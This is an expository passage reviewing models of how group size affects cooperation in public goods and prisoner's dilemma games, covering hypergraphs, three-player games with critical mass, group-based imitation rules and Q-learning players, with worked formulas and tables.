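*Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* compared groups of two to five players, using a separate population of 1,000 for each size. Players belonged to random groups and compared their average payoff per game with that of the highest earner in one of their groups. When there were just enough groups to connect everyone, the r/G at which cooperation appeared was lower for larger groups. When players joined more groups, this threshold rose towards 1, its value in a well-mixed population.

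The study attributes cooperation below r/G = 1 to nearly isolated regions where defectors rarely reach the cooperators. A calculation for a single group suggests why its size matters. Suppose each player belongs to m groups, everyone in one group cooperates, and all other players defect. Each cooperator receives r from that group and r/G from each of its other m − 1 groups, and contributes m units. A defector who shares a group with one of the cooperators receives r/G. The cooperators earn more if

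r/G > m/(G + m − 2).

A random hypergraph of 1,000 players becomes connected when players belong to roughly seven groups each. With m = 7, r/G must exceed 1 in pairs, 0.88 in groups of three, 0.78 in groups of four and 0.70 in groups of five. The required r still rises with group size, from 2 in pairs to 3.5 in groups of five.

Cooperation was harder in hypergraphs where a few players, the hubs, belonged to most of the groups. The required r/G moved towards 1, probably because the hubs connected regions that would otherwise have been isolated. In *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020) expect reciprocity among players to increase with group size when some players are much better connected than others.

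### When r grows with group size

The hypergraph study also mixed groups of different sizes in one population and let r grow with group size according to r = αG^β. If β is 0, every group has the same r, and if β is 1, every group has the same r/G. In a well-mixed population, cooperation spreads when the average r/G across a player's groups is above 1, which gives these thresholds for α:

| β | Only pairs | Half pairs, half groups of five | Only groups of five |
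|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.86 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.2 |

Adding larger groups makes cooperation harder when β is below 1 and easier when β is above 1. Simulations of 35 mixtures of group sizes from two to five agreed well with the formula, although when players belonged to few groups, cooperation appeared at a slightly lower α than predicted.

To estimate how r depends on size in real groups, the study used the number of authors on papers in 13 physics journals. The estimated r/G was highest for three authors in *Physical Review Letters* and for five in *Physical Review Applied*. But the method assumes that r/G is proportional to how often each team size occurs, so the size with the highest estimated r/G is always the most common one.

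Lee and colleagues used a random network where players had six neighbours on average and each player was at the centre of one group. Groups of 11 or more had the full r. In smaller groups, r was multiplied by (G − 1)/10 raised to the power of 0.5, 1 or 2. If r is 6 in the largest groups, the three versions give:

| Power | r in groups of 2, 6 and 11 | r/G in groups of 2, 6 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9, 4.2, 6 | 0.95, 0.71, 0.55 |
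| 1 | 0.6, 3, 6 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.06, 1.5, 6 | 0.03, 0.25, 0.55 |

To compare these versions with a uniform r, Lee and colleagues kept the average r across all groups the same. This also keeps the average return per unit contributed the same, because each of a group's G members gets r/G back from its own unit, and these returns add up to r across the group.

All three versions produced more cooperation than a uniform r. The increase was greatest with a power of 2, where cooperators survived at an average r almost half as high as in the uniform model. Cooperation still fell at first in groups of every size, but then recovered most easily in the larger groups, whereas under a uniform r it had recovered most strongly in the smallest.

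This reversal happened even with a power of 0.5, so larger groups overtook small ones despite having a lower r/G. The border calculation for square grids gives a similar result. A cooperator on a straight border needs r to be above the square root of G, so large groups are no longer at a disadvantage there if r grows with the square root of group size. A random network has no straight borders, however, so this may not explain the reversal in Lee and colleagues' model.

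Lee and colleagues' explanation is that when r is uniform, defectors invade large groups most easily, so raising r there has the greatest effect. Small groups can sustain some cooperation even at a lower r. When the researchers gave small groups the higher r instead, cooperation was slightly higher than in the uniform model at low average r, but lower at high average r.

On scale-free networks, larger groups cooperated more than smaller ones even though every group had the same r. The largest groups form around hubs, which help cooperators by playing more games. Giving larger groups a higher r still helped cooperators when conditions were harsh. At an average r of 4, cooperators died out when every group had the same r, but made up about 20% of players with a power of 1 and 50% with a power of 2.

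### Groups of three and a critical mass

In a public goods game, every contribution adds the same amount to the pool. Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023) dropped this restriction in *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*. Their 1,000 players played a random mix of two-player and three-player games, 20 per player on average, and copied each other under the Fermi rule.

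In one example, the two-player game is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and the usual R = 1 and P = 0. Defecting yields a payoff 0.5 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. The same is true in the three-player game if the other two players both cooperate or both defect. But if one cooperates and the other defects, cooperating yields a payoff 2.5 higher than defecting.

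Let x be the share of cooperators and δ the share of games with three players. A player's two co-players in a three-player game make different choices with probability 2x(1 − x), so in a well-mixed population cooperators are ahead on average by

6δx(1 − x) − 0.5.

Since x(1 − x) is never more than 1/4, cooperators can increase only if more than a third of the games have three players. If half do, cooperators increase when x is between 21% and 79%. A population that starts with less than 21% cooperators loses them all, while one that starts with more settles at 79%. If all games have three players, the threshold falls to 9% and the final share rises to 91%.

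The transition is sudden because cooperation cannot settle at a low level. As the share of three-player games passes one third, the possible final share of cooperators jumps from zero to at least half. Civilini and colleagues' simulations closely matched these predictions. Players met at random and each played many games, so the outcome depended on the total number of cooperators at the start, whereas on a grid a single compact block of cooperators may be enough.

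The jump depends on the unusual payoffs in the three-player game. If cooperating did not yield at least 0.5 more than defecting when one co-player cooperated and the other defected, no share of three-player games would produce the jump. In a public goods game with r below G, cooperating never yields more than defecting, so replacing pairs with groups of three would not produce this jump in a well-mixed population.

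Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, show that pairwise encounters can also produce the jump if they leave short-lived memories. In their model, a meeting between two cooperators creates a memory that can turn a defector into a cooperator, while other encounters create memories that turn cooperators into defectors. The memories let a sequence of pairwise meetings have the same effect as depending on two co-players at once, as in a three-player game.

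Villegas and Meloni chose the rates in this model to match the equation for the three-player game. Simulations of both models gave the same sudden transition and the same critical mass. The pairs need the memories because defectors always win the ordinary two-player game at these payoffs.

They also compared pairs with groups of three on a triangular grid, using three-player payoffs that do not cause a jump. Cooperators disappeared gradually in both cases, with the exponents of directed percolation, as in earlier grid models. But with T = 1.1, cooperators needed a higher S to survive in groups of three (above 0.26) than in pairs (above 0.04).

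### Copying from successful groups

A defector earns more than the cooperators in its group, but groups with more cooperators earn more on average. Suppose r = 2 and groups have four members. In a group with three cooperators, the cooperators get 0.5 each, the defector gets 1.5, and the average is 0.75. In a group with one cooperator, the average is 0.25. A player who copies the highest earner in the first group becomes a defector, while one who copies a random member of that group has a three-in-four chance of becoming a cooperator.

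Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *When groups attract*, compared three ways to choose whom to copy:

- Under the individual rule, a player picks one of its groups at random, then favours the members who earn most.
- Under the group rule, it favours the groups with the highest average payoff, then copies a random member.
- Under the combined rule, it favours successful groups and then successful members.

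Selection is weak. Players occasionally switch strategy at random, so neither strategy disappears permanently. Cooperation counts as favoured if cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run.

In a large population where each player belongs to m groups, the group rule favours cooperation if r/G is above m/(m + G − 1). Under the individual rule, r/G must be above 1, as in a well-mixed population. If everyone belongs to two groups of four, r/G must be above 0.40 under the group rule, 0.77 under the combined rule and 1 under the individual rule.

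The three rules had the same order in all 24 real networks that Wang and colleagues examined. In five networks of political collaboration, the average thresholds were 0.10, 0.85 and 1.21. When players could also copy each other's rule, cooperators were more likely to use the group rule than either of the others. The difference could be small, as in a network of co-authors in history, where cooperators using the group rule made up 15.1% of players, compared with 12.8% for those using the individual rule and 12.7% for those using the combined rule.

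When all three rules compete, intermediate group sizes favour cooperation most, because two effects of group size oppose each other. One is that, at the same r/G, a cooperator makes a larger group more attractive to copy. A contribution raises the group's average payoff by (r − 1)/G, or r/G − 1/G, so at r/G = 0.8 the increase is 0.3 in a pair and 0.7 in a group of ten.

But if each group contains much of the population, the groups share many members and players have fewer distinct groups to compare. In the extreme case, everyone belongs to the same group, so players cannot use group success to decide whom to copy, and copying successful individuals favours defectors.

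Wang and colleagues estimate that the threshold is the same when all three rules compete as under the combined rule alone. Adding up the group and individual effects in their model gives these thresholds for 100 players who belong to two groups each:

| Group size | r/G must be above | r must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 18.3 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 25.0 |

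Groups of about six need the lowest return per unit contributed, but pairs still do best if every group has the same r. The intermediate optimum therefore depends on comparing groups at the same r/G.

Wang and colleagues give a different formula for finite populations, in which an intermediate optimum exists only if players belong to fewer than two groups on average. As the population grows, the formula behind the table approaches their large-population threshold, but their finite-population formula does not. The table's formula also better fits their calculations for 16,469 artificial hypergraphs of 100 players, in which cooperation first rose slightly with average group size and then fell.

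They also found that cooperation peaked at intermediate group sizes in two simpler arrangements. When many otherwise separate groups shared one member, groups of about seven had the most cooperation. When each group sent one member to a shared central group, the best size fell from nine to five as the number of groups increased. Both results are for r/G = 1, where players get back all that they contribute, so they do not show that cooperation would survive in a real dilemma.

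### Learning from one's own payoffs

In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (Ku, Ou and colleagues, 2026), players learn from their own experience instead of copying others. They use Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning in which a player tries actions and repeats those that have worked well. Each player estimates the long-run value of cooperating and of defecting separately for each possible number of cooperating neighbours. It usually chooses the action with the higher estimate, but chooses at random in 1% of rounds.

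After each round, the player updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × (payoff + 0.9 × best estimate for the next round).

The first 0.9 and the 0.1 determine how quickly new experience replaces old. The last 0.9 is the weight on the future.

Ku and colleagues placed 2,500 such players on a square grid and gave each one between 1 and 12 neighbours. Players played separate two-player prisoner's dilemmas and averaged their payoffs, so changing the number of neighbours did not change the number of players in each game. After two million rounds, cooperation was highest with three neighbours. On scale-free networks, it was highest among players with four.

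The time players spent on each strategy helps explain the peak. With one neighbour, they almost always defected, apart from random choices. With three, they typically cooperated for about six rounds and then defected for about 15, so they cooperated in a little under 30% of rounds. With 12, they rarely cooperated for more than one round at a time, but they switched strategy in 14% of rounds, so they had not settled on defection.

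According to Ku and colleagues, players with few neighbours have too little information to find opportunities for mutual cooperation, while players with many neighbours have too much to learn. A player with three neighbours has to learn eight estimates, and one with 12 has to learn 26. Many of these are for situations that hardly ever occur, such as having ten cooperating neighbours. Faster learning increased cooperation in large neighbourhoods, where experience was scarce, and reduced it in small ones, which supports this explanation.

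Cooperation may also have been low with one or two neighbours because players often did not pick each other. Each player picked its neighbours at random from those nearby. If these choices were independent, a player with one neighbour had only a one-in-four chance that the neighbour had picked it in return. Its behaviour therefore usually could not directly affect the player who determined its payoff, so it had little reason to cooperate.

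Models with imitation have also produced a peak in cooperation at intermediate neighbourhood sizes, because large neighbourhoods break up the compact clusters that protect cooperators. Ku and colleagues, however, saw no obvious clusters, and they could reproduce the peak with equations that ignore players' positions. These equations take the players' preferences from the simulations, so they do not explain how those preferences arise.

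Hubs almost never cooperated in the scale-free networks, whereas in many imitation models they sustain cooperation. When the weight on the future was 0.7 or less, cooperation was negligible at every neighbourhood size.

### Learners in a changing environment

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses Q-learning but varies the number of players in each game. Its public goods game has a good state with multiplication factor r_A and a bad state with a lower factor, r_B. After each round in the good state, the game moves to the bad state with probability equal to the share of defectors in the group. It returns to the good state only if everyone cooperates.

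Suppose everyone cooperates in both states, and one player considers defecting once in the good state. It saves its contribution of 1 but loses its own share of the return, so it gains 1 − r_A/G. With probability 1/G, its defection also moves the group to the bad state for one round, which costs the player r_A − r_B. If γ is the weight on the next round, the expected loss is γ(r_A − r_B)/G. Defecting does not pay if this loss is greater than the gain, which is the case when

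G < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B).

With r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit on group size is 3 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 4.35. In a group of four, a player gains 0.25 by defecting but can expect to lose 0.34. In a group of five, the player gains 0.40 and can expect to lose 0.27. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable in groups of four but not in groups of five.

Players must also have a reason to cooperate in the bad state. A single defector there prevents the recovery and so loses γ(r_A − r_B), or 1.35 in this example. It gains at most its contribution of 1, so defecting lowers its payoff in a group of any size. Geng and colleagues' condition applies when this loss is at least 1.

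Large groups do worse for two reasons. A defector loses a smaller return from its own contribution, and it is less likely to cause the collapse. Both effects come from keeping r_A and r_B the same for every group size. If they grew in proportion to G, with r_A/G = 0.75 and r_B/G = 0.375 as in the group of four, cooperation would be stable in groups of any size.

Universal defection is also stable, so players may not learn to cooperate. A third possibility is to cooperate in the good state and defect in the bad one. With the same numbers, this is stable in groups of up to 20, because players have much more to lose when a single collapse can end cooperation almost permanently. But this kind of cooperation is fragile, because a random defection can cause the same collapse.

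In simulations with 105 players, r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, players who initially preferred defection learned to cooperate in groups of three. Cooperation was less common in larger groups. Unlike imitators, these learners do not need surviving cooperators to copy, because they occasionally try cooperation themselves. They can therefore recover from universal defection without going through the enduring and expanding periods of the spatial models.

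Geng and colleagues also measured how quickly players learned to cooperate when each belonged to two, four or eight groups of three. Cooperation spread sooner in the sparser networks, where players belonged to fewer groups. Players update their estimates after a batch of rounds, and those in fewer groups average fewer results, so their estimates fluctuate more. A run of good results from cooperating can then more easily move these players away from defection.

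These fluctuations are inversely proportional to the square root of the number of results, so players in two groups have roughly twice as much noise as players in eight. Noise can also disrupt cooperation once players have learned it, but in these simulations it mainly helped them escape defection. Every group had three members, so players learned faster because they joined fewer groups, not because the groups were smaller.
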